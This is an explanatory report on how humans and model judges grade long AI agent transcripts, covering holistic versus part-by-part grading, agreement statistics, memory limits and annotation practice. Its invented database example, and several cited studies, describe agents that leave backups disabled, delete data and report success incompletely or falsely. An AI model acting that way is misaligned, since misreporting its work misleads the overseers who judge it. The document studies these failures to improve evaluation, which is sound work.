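# Judging long AI agent transcripts: whole or in parts

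## What a long agent transcript is, and two ways to judge it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, opening web pages or editing files, and decides for itself what to do next. The software around the agent keeps a record of each attempt, called a transcript. People read transcripts to decide how well the agent did, whether it broke any rules, and whether to trust it with similar work. A person can read a transcript of a dozen exchanges from start to finish and judge it. Many agents now work for far longer, so graders must choose between judging the transcript whole and splitting the job into smaller judgements. The choice affects which faults a grader can find, how often two graders agree, and what the final grade means.

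### Agents, runs and transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, using tools, making decisions one after another in a loop, and working out for itself how to do the task. A chatbot may use tools too, but mostly to answer a user's particular request.

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a grade applies to a single run, and judging the agent requires several runs. A *step* is one action by the agent together with the response it received. The *transcript* is the ordered record of the run's messages, reasoning text (where the system exposes it), tool calls and tool results. Many papers call the transcript a "trajectory" or "trace", and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial"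 for a run.

Take an invented case. A company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server and free the space on the old one. The agent takes 60 steps, of which these are five:

| Step | Reasoning text | Action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The nightly backup locks the tables and would interrupt the copy. | Switch off the backup job | Job disabled |
| 13 | The tables are free. Start with the customer records. | Copy the customer table to the new server | 412,067 rows copied |
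| 46 | Before removing anything, check that the copies are complete. | Compare row counts on both servers | All counts match |
| 47 | The copies are complete and the brief asks for the disk space. | Delete the old tables | 9 tables deleted |
| 60 | The application runs on the new server and its tests pass. | Report that the migration succeeded | Run ends |

Each of these steps is defensible. Pausing a backup during a large copy is a reasonable precaution, the agent compared the row counts before it deleted anything, and the closing report is true but incomplete. But the agent never switched the backup on again. From step 47 onward, the company has only one current copy of its data and no job that would make another, and the report doesn't mention this. No single line contains the fault, so a reader can find it only by connecting step 47 with the backup pause 35 steps earlier.

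Sixty steps is an ordinary length for an agent transcript. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects runs of agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. These runs averaged 55 steps and ranged from 5 to 149. Each step includes a screenshot, a reasoning trace, a description of the action and the code that performed it, so even an average run contains a lot of material.

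Research tasks produce far more text. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning project and write it up as a paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, that would be close to ten million words if it were all English prose. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents (further agents that take on part of the job) 79 times. The sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens, or roughly 145,000 per launch. A single line in the main agent's record may therefore stand for as much text as a novel, so counting steps is a poor guide to how much there is to read. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the transcripts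 of long runs too large for consistent expert review.

### One verdict or many

A *holistic judgement* is one verdict or score that the judge gives the whole run without scoring its parts first. *Decomposed grading* means scoring parts of a run, or separate criteria, and then combining the scores with an aggregation rule, such as an average.

Schools and universities faced this choice long before anyone graded agents. A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, and *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how educational assessment separates analytic rubrics from holistic ones. Markers using an analytic rubric score each criterion separately, which gives students something to work on. A holistic rubric calls for one overall judgement, which is faster but less informative.

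A student essay, however, is short enough that both kinds of marker read all of it. Judges can divide the grading of a long transcript by time or by criterion. Judges who divide it by time grade individual steps or *subgoals*, which are milestones that someone can check separately, such as "all tables copied" or "application connected to the new server". Judges who divide it by criterion keep the record whole and give separate scores for, say, the completeness of the data, security and the honesty of the final report.

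These divisions fail in different places. Suppose that a judge receives only steps 40 to 50 of the database run. The judge has little to read and sees an agent that checks its copies and then deletes the originals, as the brief asked. Those eleven steps contain no mention of a backup. If other judges grade the remaining steps in the same way, all 60 pass, and averaging the 60 grades will not reveal the fault.

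Now suppose a judge has the whole transcript and one question: could the company recover its data if the new server failed tonight? This judge has a reason to look for the backup and will probably find step 12. But someone has to think of that question first, and a rubric that covers only completeness, downtime and the accuracy of the report would pass the run on every item. Dividing the judging by criterion also doesn't reduce the reading, since each question may send the judge back through all 60 steps.

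Graders can also score every step on every criterion. With five criteria and 60 steps, that makes 300 separate marks, which helps explain why people hesitate to do it by hand.

Some questions about a transcript can't be split up by time. Dubois and colleagues distinguish message-level signals, such as whether a piece of reasoning contains a fallacy, from transcript-level signals, such as whether the agent solved the task after first refusing. A transcript-level question can't be answered from any single step. The missing backup is a fault of this kind because it lies in the relation between steps.

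Part grades, on the other hand, preserve information that a pass or fail verdict loses. Anthropic's guide recommends partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, because that agent did better than one that failed immediately. A single score out of ten for the whole run could reflect the same difference, so the example is more an argument against pass-or-fail verdicts than an argument for grading in parts. But only part grades show where the run went wrong.

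### Outcome and process

A separate question is what the judge is judging. The *outcome* is the state of the world when the run ends. Anthropic's illustration is an agent that closes by announcing that it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The *process* is the way the agent got there. It is tempting to equate outcome grading with holistic judgement and process grading with going step by step, but all four combinations exist, as the database run shows:

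| | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgement | Is the new database a fit replacement for the old one? | Did the agent carry out the migration with due care? |
| Decomposed grading | Are all rows present? Does the application run? Is a backup job active? | Did the agent check the copies before deleting? Could it have undone each deletion? Did it report every setting it changed? |

Anthropic's guide leans toward judging the outcome. Anthropic found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. But an airline might well want its agent to leave that loophole alone, and then the path would matter a great deal. The guide also recommends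 grading parts of the transcript for some tasks, and reading transcripts routinely.

Research on mathematical reasoning gives some support for looking at the process. *trajectory-judge* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that feedback on individual steps trained better solution checkers than feedback on final answers alone. Step feedback was also needed to get correct reasoning steps, according to the same summary, even where the two kinds of feedback led to similar error rates on final answers.

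For agents, the most direct evidence comes from Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, and examined the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these concealed a violation, such as a misstatement of company policy or a false claim to have done something. They call such runs corrupt successes. The percentages are high partly because a violation on any one of six dimensions disqualified a run, and the dimensions include leaving a customer's question unanswered, which is much less serious than bypassing an authorisation rule. The judge was also a language model, GPT-5, which was one of the three agents under test. They did analyse 131 cases by hand, and found flaws in the benchmark as well as in the agents. The percentages are therefore rough, but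 the basic finding, that an agent can reach a correct end state through a bad procedure, does not depend on them.

*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, gives every run one verdict on outcome and another on process. A run that passes on outcome but fails on process is a "false-pass". The UK's AI Security Institute likewise notes that two agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions, misreport progress or omit important information.

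Whether the database run is a false-pass depends on what the outcome check covers. A judge who only counts rows on the new server would pass the run, while a judge who also checks for an active backup job would fail it without opening the transcript. A better outcome check can therefore catch some faults of process, but only those that are still visible in the final state. If the agent had turned the backup job back on at step 59, the final state would look sound, and only the transcript would show that the data had been unprotected for twelve steps.

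### Reliability, validity and kappa

Grades from either method can be checked for *reliability* and *validity*. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same run agree. Validity is how well a grade measures the quality the graders want to know about. Aich and colleagues explain that measurement theory treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

The database run shows why reliability is not sufficient. Ten judges who each grade all 60 steps one at a time might pass every step, agreeing perfectly on a wrong conclusion. Pilditch and colleagues apply the same reasoning to labels produced by language models. They treat stable labels and agreement between models as evidence about reliability, but hold that validity requires comparison with some ground truth, usually the validated judgement of a human expert. When the grader is the human expert, that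 judgement can't serve as an independent check.

Reliability is easier to measure, but the obvious measure misleads. Suppose that two judges each grade the same 100 runs. Each passes 90, and they give the same verdict on 90:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high. But two judges who each passed nine runs in ten at random, without reading anything, would also agree most of the time. Both would pass a given run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone yields agreement of 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

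kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Wang and colleagues describe values above 0.8 as excellent. Kappa is modest here because, as the table shows, the judges agreed on only 5 of the 15 runs that at least one of them failed.

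The same 90% agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how many runs each judge passes. If each judge had passed 50 of the 100 runs, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. If Judge B had passed every run, the judges would still agree on 90, but chance agreement would also be 0.90, so kappa would be zero.

This matters for long transcripts because most steps in most runs are unremarkable. Suppose two judges grade the database run step by step, and both notice the problem with the backup. One marks step 12, where the protection stopped, and the other marks step 47, where the lack of it became dangerous. They agree on 58 of 60 steps, or 97%, but kappa is −0.02, slightly worse than chance. If asked for a single verdict on the run, both would have failed it for the same reason.

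## How much of a transcript a human judge can keep in mind

To connect steps 12 and 47 of the database run, a judge has to remember the paused backup through 34 steps about other things. Whether the judge can do this depends partly on working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. Psychologists agree that working memory is small but disagree about how small it is and how far expertise can extend it.

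### Chunks and the limits of working memory

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and then repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words. If memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who can repeat seven decimal digits, at about 3.3 bits each, could repeat only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, at about 10 bits each. Miller concluded that the span depends on the number of items, which he called chunks, and hardly at all on how much information each one contains.

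A chunk is a group that a person has learned to treat as one unit. Someone learning Morse code hears separate dots and dashes at first, then letters, and later whole words. Miller called this regrouping "recoding" and described how the psychologist Sidney Smith practised it on himself. Smith could remember twelve digits, each between 0 and 7. He then taught himself to hear every three binary digits as one such digit, so that 101 became 5, which raised the number of binary digits he could remember to about 36. Volunteers who studied a recoding scheme for only five or ten minutes gained less than Miller expected. He thought they were losing part of the next group while still translating the last one. A judge who has to work out what each command does may miss part of what follows in the same way.

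Miller did not put much weight on the number seven. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), by Nelson Cowan, describes it as a rough estimate and puts the real limit at three to five chunks. People recall this few when they cannot rehearse the list silently. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a well-learned pair of words. Three or four chunks can still hold a lot of information if each is a familiar grouping. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for a reader who knows the American emergency number and James Bond.

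Counting chunks is harder than these examples suggest. The same paper cites spans of about eight for digits and six for concrete words, but only one or two for pictures of shaded cubes. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which recall fell as lists grew longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. One explanation is that some chunks break up into their parts. Researchers still debate how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

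For a transcript of 60 steps, it hardly matters whether the limit is four or seven, because either way the judge will be relying on a summary of what has happened so far. Miller thought that people usually recode events by putting them into their own words, then remember the words and later fill in details that fit. He traced the errors of eyewitnesses to this habit. By step 47, a judge of the database run may remember something like "it copied the tables and checked the copies", which is accurate but leaves out the backup.

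### What expertise changes

In *Long-Term Working Memory*, Ericsson and Kintsch (1995) proposed that skilled people get around the four-chunk limit by storing material in long-term memory as they go. They keep only a few cues in mind, each of which leads back to a larger body of stored material. This would help explain how people can follow a novel. Hambrick (1998), summarizing the paper, explains that readers need information from earlier in a text to make sense of what they are reading, particularly when the text is technical and full of jargon.

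Some of the evidence comes from experiments that interrupted readers with an unrelated task. The readers took slightly longer over the next sentence but understood the text as well as before. If their memory had held only the last few chunks, they would have lost track of the text after the interruption.

The skill does not transfer freely, however. Ericsson had earlier helped train a student whose span for digits rose from 7 to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. The student was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters gave him letters, his span fell back to about six. In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson therefore describe long-term working memory as something experts have in their own domain.

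Delaney (2018) reviews long-term working memory theory alongside a rival, template theory, in which experts store information quickly by filling slots in a familiar pattern. He argues that long-term working memory theory still needs models precise enough to make testable predictions. Without such models, nobody can use the theory to calculate how many steps a given expert should be able to follow.

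Either theory would favour a database administrator as the judge of the database run. An administrator knows that a paused backup has to start again, and so might read steps 13 to 60 looking for the restart. A judge who has never run a database would see step 12 as one setting among many. The two may both read transcripts fluently, but only the administrator has a reason to remember the pause. Familiarity with the task may therefore matter more for grading than familiarity with agents. A long run can also move from databases to networking to statistics, and a judge may be an expert in only part of it.

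### Faults spread across a document

No published study appears to have measured working memory in people who judge agent transcripts. Researchers have instead recorded what these judges conclude and how often they agree. Annotators for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents, marked the step that caused a failure separately from the step where it first became visible. A mistake at step 12, for example, might not show until step 47. Finding the cause is hard even for people looking for it. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators named exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time. Neither study shows whether memory was the difficulty.

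The closest evidence comes from code review, where a programmer checks a colleague's changes for defects. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested 50 developers, 46 of them professionals. Each reviewed one small change and two large ones from an open-source text editor. The researchers had planted extra defects in the changes. Some defects were delocalized, meaning a reviewer had to combine information from several places to find them. In one, a piece of code passed two values in the wrong order, which a reviewer could see only by comparing it with the definition elsewhere. The missing backup is delocalized in the same sense.

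After the reviews, 45 of the developers took a memory test in which they remembered sequences of three to seven letters while solving a sum after each letter. Baum and colleagues compared the scores with the defects found, using Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings match (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation). Tau was 0.24 for delocalized defects and −0.01 for all others. Working memory therefore seemed to help only where reviewers had to connect separate places in the code.

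A tau of 0.24 is a weak association and doesn't prove that memory was the cause. The plotted results suggested that reviewers needed a good memory to find many delocalized defects, but that a good memory didn't guarantee they would, and the time a reviewer spent was a stronger factor. The developers also scored well above the expected average on the memory test, so the sample may have had too few low scorers to show the full effect.

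The size of the change mattered more. The small change showed reviewers 31 lines of new code, and the large ones 233 and 490. From the average counts that Baum and colleagues report, it is possible to work out the share of defects that reviewers found:

| | Small change | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects visible in one place | 50% | 38% |
| Delocalized defects | 76% | 27% |

The small change contained only one delocalized defect and two of the other kind, so the rows are only loosely comparable. It is fairer to compare defects of the same type. Reviewers found the swapped values in the small change 76% of the time, and found two similar swaps in a large change 38% and 32% of the time. But overloaded memory may not be the cause of the drop. If it were, the drop should have been steeper for developers with low memory scores, and the data showed no reliable sign of that. The reviewers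 may have put less effort per line into the long reviews. They also tired or lost interest, spending an average of 21 minutes on the second large review, against 30 on the first. A grader who reads several long transcripts in one sitting might well do the same.

### Notes and search

Memory evidently still matters even when a judge can reread the transcript, because a reader has to suspect a connection before going back to check it. Developers in the code-review experiment could scroll back and search, and some searched a great deal, but their memory scores still bore some relation to the delocalized defects they found.

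Search works very well once the judge has that suspicion. A judge who wonders at step 47 whether a backup exists can search for "backup", find within seconds that step 12 disabled the backup job, and confirm that no later step turned it back on. It is hard to confirm from memory that something never happened in 48 steps. But search finds only the words the judge thinks of, and an agent might have disabled the job using a number or a file name that doesn't contain the word "backup".

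A judge can rely less on memory by listing everything the agent changes temporarily and crossing out each entry when the agent restores it. If the agent turns off backups at step 12 and hasn't turned them back on by step 60, "backup off, step 12" is still on the list. The judge doesn't have to remember the change, but does have to recognize at step 12 that it belongs on the list. Someone who notes only errors would not write it down, because step 12 contains no error. Expertise also helps a judge decide what to write down, and a prompt may too. According to the research magazine Horizons, a University of Zurich study found that checklists make the search for code errors more efficient.

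Knowing the question in advance also helps. Miller cites experiments in which observers saw a display with several attributes for a fraction of a second. They reported an attribute more accurately if the experimenter named it beforehand rather than afterwards, presumably because otherwise they had to attend to all of them. Reading a transcript takes hours, so the parallel is distant, but the result fits the case of the judge who starts by asking whether the company could recover its data and so does not have to watch for everything.

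### From many steps to one judgement

Even a judge who remembers every step has to turn them into a verdict. Psychologists have studied how people similarly compress pleasant and unpleasant episodes in memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this again but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still painful but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it involved more pain overall.

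The *peak-end rule* and *duration neglect* explain the choice. Under the peak-end rule, how good or bad people remember an episode being is close to the average of its most intense moment and its final moment. Duration neglect means that the episode's length has little effect on that memory. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found both in people's ratings of pleasant and unpleasant film clips.

Ariely and Zauberman (2000) showed in *On the Making of an Experience* that people rate an improving experience above a worsening one, even if both contain the same moments, but that the difference shrinks when the experience is divided into separate segments. People then seem to rate each segment and weight the segments more equally, so the final trend matters less.

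All these studies concern felt experience. Someone who says that the longer trial was less unpleasant isn't making a factual mistake, but a judge who passes an unsafe run because it ended well is making one. Judges can also reread the transcript, and they usually have criteria. The findings are a reason to test judges for such effects, but they can't be used to predict judges' grades.

If graders followed the peak-end rule, the database run would score well, because no step looks alarming when the judge reads it and the run ends with a working application and a cheerful report. Duration neglect would matter in the variant where the agent restores the backup before the end. A judge prone to it would treat a one-step gap and a twelve-step gap much alike, although the longer gap would leave the company exposed for much longer.

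Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) studied something nearer to grading, namely how people revise a belief as evidence comes in. Their *belief-adjustment model* treats the current belief as an anchor and moves it with each new item. Let the belief be the judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the agent did good work, and let *w* be the strength of an item:

after good evidence: new belief = old belief + *w* × (1 − old belief)

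after bad evidence: new belief = old belief − *w* × old belief

Good evidence closes part of the distance to 1, and bad evidence removes part of whatever belief there is. Suppose that the judge starts at 0.5 and meets one good item and one bad item, each with a strength of 0.6:

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.32 |
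| Bad, then good | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68 |

The two judges see the same evidence, but one ends up doubtful and the other fairly confident. The later item has more influence because bad news lowers a belief more when it is high, and good news raises it more when it is low.

This happens when people update their belief after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish this updating from judging at the end, when people combine all the items into one impression and adjust their starting belief once. One good and one bad item of equal strength could then cancel out, leaving the belief at 0.5 in either order. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, people who judged short, simple series at the end tended to give more weight to the early items. When the evidence was complex, people seemed to update as they went along even if they had to answer only at the end, so the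 late items weighed more.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model does not settle whether the start or the end of a 60-step run will dominate a judge's verdict. The material in a transcript this long is complex, which gives late evidence more weight, but they also expected people to grow less sensitive to new evidence in a long series, which gives early evidence more weight.

It does show how a worry can fade. Imagine a judge whose belief is at 0.5 when they reach step 12. The paused backup alarms them, and their belief falls to 0.20. The next 34 steps are routine, and each closes 5% of the remaining distance to 1, so by step 46 their belief has climbed to 0.86. A judge who noticed nothing at step 12 would have reached 0.91. The gap between the two judges has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.05, although nothing in those 34 steps bears on the backup. A judge who grew less sensitive along the way would recover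 less, but their belief would still drift upward.

Even this judge does better than most would. In the model, each item is good or bad when it arrives, but step 12 becomes bad only in light of step 47, so most judges would have to revise an earlier score. Neither updating the score at each step nor waiting until the end to give one ensures that they do.

### Early and late positions

Code review also offers evidence on whether order affects real work. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's place has little to do with its importance. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 138 Java projects. Files lower in the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

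Fewer comments might just mean fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had 106 participants, mostly software developers, review five short files with one defect in the first and another in the last. About half of the participants saw those two files in swapped positions. One defect was a missing "break" statement, a familiar mistake that programmers can recognize at a glance. The other was a corner case in which the code left out customers at level 2, although the documentation promised them a discount.

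| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the missing break could easily be chance. The difference for the corner case was large: 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it in the first file and 18 of 50 (36%) in the last, a 64% drop in the odds of finding it. Participants also kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for defects that take more mental effort, since finding the corner case required comparing code with its description. They did not test this explanation, and two defects are too few to establish it.

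The effect looks much weaker in the history of real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, followed files from 330,343 pull requests to see whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. It was for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth, and the overall correlation between position and later bug fixes was only 0.022. The measure is crude, because they identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' messages and assumed that the earlier review had missed the bug. The results can't rule out a strong effect on particular kinds of defect, but they don't support the idea that reviewers generally miss most of what comes last.

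In the database run, the judge has to notice that the agent never turns the backup on again after step 47. This takes more effort than spotting a familiar error, and the judge has to do it over the last thirteen steps, where a tired reader is likely to skim. Unlike a list of files, a transcript stops making sense if it is rearranged, but a judge can read the closing steps twice or start with them. Judges may not realize they need to do this. In the file-order experiment, 73% of participants said that position had made no difference to whether they found the corner case.

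## Giving one verdict on a whole run

Someone who gives one verdict on a whole run has to read all of it, and memory and reading order can both distort the result. Researchers who need dependable verdicts therefore decide on the question beforehand, ask for written reasons, have several people judge the same run separately, and recheck the runs on which the judges disagree.

Two projects have documented this procedure on a large scale, because they needed human verdicts to test model judges (language models that grade runs) against. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps, in which agents used websites, Android apps, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 1,302 runs by agents using a web browser.

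### Fixing the question

An ambiguous task has no right verdict. Annotators for Sun and colleagues wrote about 1,500 task instructions, and other annotators removed those that were ambiguous, unanswerable or impossible in the software provided, leaving about 800. A grader usually has to accept the task as given, but can write down how to interpret an unclear instruction before seeing what the agent did. Otherwise, the grader may choose the interpretation that makes the run look good.

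The judge also needs rules for what counts as success in awkward cases. Sun and colleagues failed any run in which the agent had not found or checked its answer in the environment, even if the answer was correct. For example, an agent that gives a museum's opening hours from memory fails. They also told model judges to fail a run if a login wall or similar obstacle permanently blocked it, however sensibly the agent behaved, and to disregard detours and mistakes if the agent eventually reached the right result.

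Under that last rule, the database run might well count as a success despite the missing backup. It might also get a yes to the question Lù and colleagues asked their annotators: "Was the sequence of actions successful in achieving the goal?"

Both projects deal with this by asking about harm separately. Lù and colleagues also asked whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. If a user asks for one product and the agent buys several irrelevant ones too, the annotator flags a side effect whether or not the task succeeded. Annotators for Sun and colleagues rated each successful run for "alignment", or how well the actions matched what the user wanted. The lowest rating was for lasting harm, such as deleting emails that the user had only asked the agent to read. Leaving a backup job switched off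 seems to belong here too. Only one of the 440 successful runs received this rating, and the researchers removed it from the alignment data as a safety concern, so their ratings provide almost no evidence of how well people recognize such cases.

A grader who wants a single verdict to cover harm has to word the question so that harm can affect the answer. A judge asked "Would you sign off this migration as finished?" has more reason to fail the database run than one asked "Did the agent complete the migration?"

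### Reading the record and writing reasons

In both projects, annotators used a purpose-built viewer that showed the screenshot, the action and the agent's reasoning at each step. The six annotators in *OSReward* were computer-science graduate students who tried out the software before judging how agents had used it. They read the full record of each run, not only the final screen. The six in *AgentRewardBench* did research on web agents and could inspect the website when a screenshot wasn't enough to decide.

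The agent's own account is the easiest part of a transcript to read, but it can be wrong. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the model judge accepted the claim. In a run from *OSReward*, the agent's narration suggested that nothing was wrong, but a command the task required appears nowhere in the record. A judge therefore has to check the agent's claims against the computer's responses and look for anything missing that should be in the record.

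People make these mistakes too. Sun and colleagues assembled 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed. Many of the failed runs read like completed tasks, and the researchers report that the set briefly fooled even trained annotators.

Sun and colleagues required their annotators to write down the reasons for every verdict. They expected this to discourage snap judgements and give senior reviewers something specific to examine, but did not test whether it improved the verdicts. For a long transcript, reasons are most useful if they cite steps. A colleague can check "backup off at step 12, never restored, old tables deleted at step 47" in a minute or two, but would have to reread the run to check "careless with data".

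### Independent judges and disagreements

Sun and colleagues had three annotators independently judge each of 1,128 runs. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and those verdicts stood. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together and settled on a verdict by discussion, a step called meta-review. The researchers also discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures.

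A majority vote would have taken less work than meta-review, but it is risky when a fault is hard to find. Suppose two judges pass the database run and the third correctly fails it because of the backup. A vote would overrule the third judge, but reviewers who read that judge's reasons can check step 12 themselves.

Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 83.3% of the time. This follows from the 75% of verdicts that were unanimous, because when three people split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but works with more than two judges. They do not define "calibrated", and the ordinary alpha must be lower. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least 50%, so 83.3% agreement gives an alpha of at most about (0.833 −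 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.67, which is a fairer figure than 0.797 to compare with other studies.

In *AgentRewardBench*, one annotator judged most runs, and annotators discussed ambiguous cases until they settled on an answer. To measure agreement, a second annotator judged a GPT-4o agent's runs on one of the five benchmarks. The two verdicts on success matched for 89.3% of these runs. Experts passed about 42% of that agent's runs, so if both annotators passed roughly that share, chance agreement would be 51% and kappa about 0.78. This looks better than the result in *OSReward*, but the tasks and runs were different, and we can't infer from one agent's runs how reliable the other verdicts are.

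Careful procedures still leave errors. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set in *OSReward*, they found that 18 verdicts (nearly 5%) were simply wrong. The share is probably lower among ordinary runs, because most of the candidates were contentious.

All this work on *OSReward* took Sun and colleagues about 800 person-hours, or roughly 43 minutes for each of the 1,128 runs. Even if the three annotators had spent all of that time reading, they would have averaged only 14 minutes each per run. The research run in *Transect* is much longer, at roughly ten million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours to read it, nearly as long as all the work on *OSReward* took.

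### Judging the finished work

A judge can also give one verdict on what the agent produced, without reading the steps it took. *Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, compares such verdicts with automated tests. METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR then ran the tests the developers had written for the same tasks, and the agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

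METR then reviewed one run by hand for each of 15 tasks, having no time for the other three. The reviewers asked whether the project could merge the code (accept it into the main version) without substantial further work. The answer was no for all 15, including the four that had passed the tests. They looked for five failure modes:

| Failure mode | Among 11 runs that failed the tests | Among 4 runs that passed the tests |
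|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Each 25% in the last column is a single run, so small differences mean little. But the tests did not check documentation or formatting, so their results gave a reviewer almost no evidence about either. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the code that passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers spent on an average task. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the original developers.

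METR warns that both projects are mature and have higher standards than many software projects. It also chose tasks that came with good tests, and such tasks may be clearer than most. It did little to tune the agent.

METR calls this review holistic, but the reviewers marked each submission separately for each of five failure modes and accepted it only if it had none of them. Using a list of failure modes already divides the judgement into parts. The rule is also strict, since a formatting error is enough to reject code that works.

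A larger study by METR, published in March 2026, came closer to a single verdict. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems scored by automated tests. Four active maintainers, the developers who decide what a project accepts, reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents for three of the benchmark's projects. They also reviewed 47 written by humans, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written which. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

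The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

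METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the human-written changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for later models. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests. In a small, non-random check, this was wrong for one of 27 problems.

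Anyone who relies on a single expert should worry about the 68%. The human-written changes in the sample averaged about 17 lines, and other reviewers had already approved them. The missing checks may explain some of the rejections, but METR also thinks the final decision is partly subjective. There is little reason to expect one expert reading a 60-step transcript to be more consistent.

People are sometimes more lenient than automated checks. The checks that Lù and colleagues examined passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena benchmark, the checks gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than one built on GPT-4o (29.5% against 25.6%), but the experts gave the GPT-4o agent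 the higher rate (42.3% against 33.3%).

METR's reviewers judged the submitted code, not the transcript. Their verdicts show whether the work was fit for use, but are only indirect evidence about how well people judge long records. Reviewers also can't always tell from the code how the agent obtained it. In the August study, METR found that the agent had sometimes come across the human developer's solution online, and excluded those runs. A reviewer who saw only the code might have been impressed by it.

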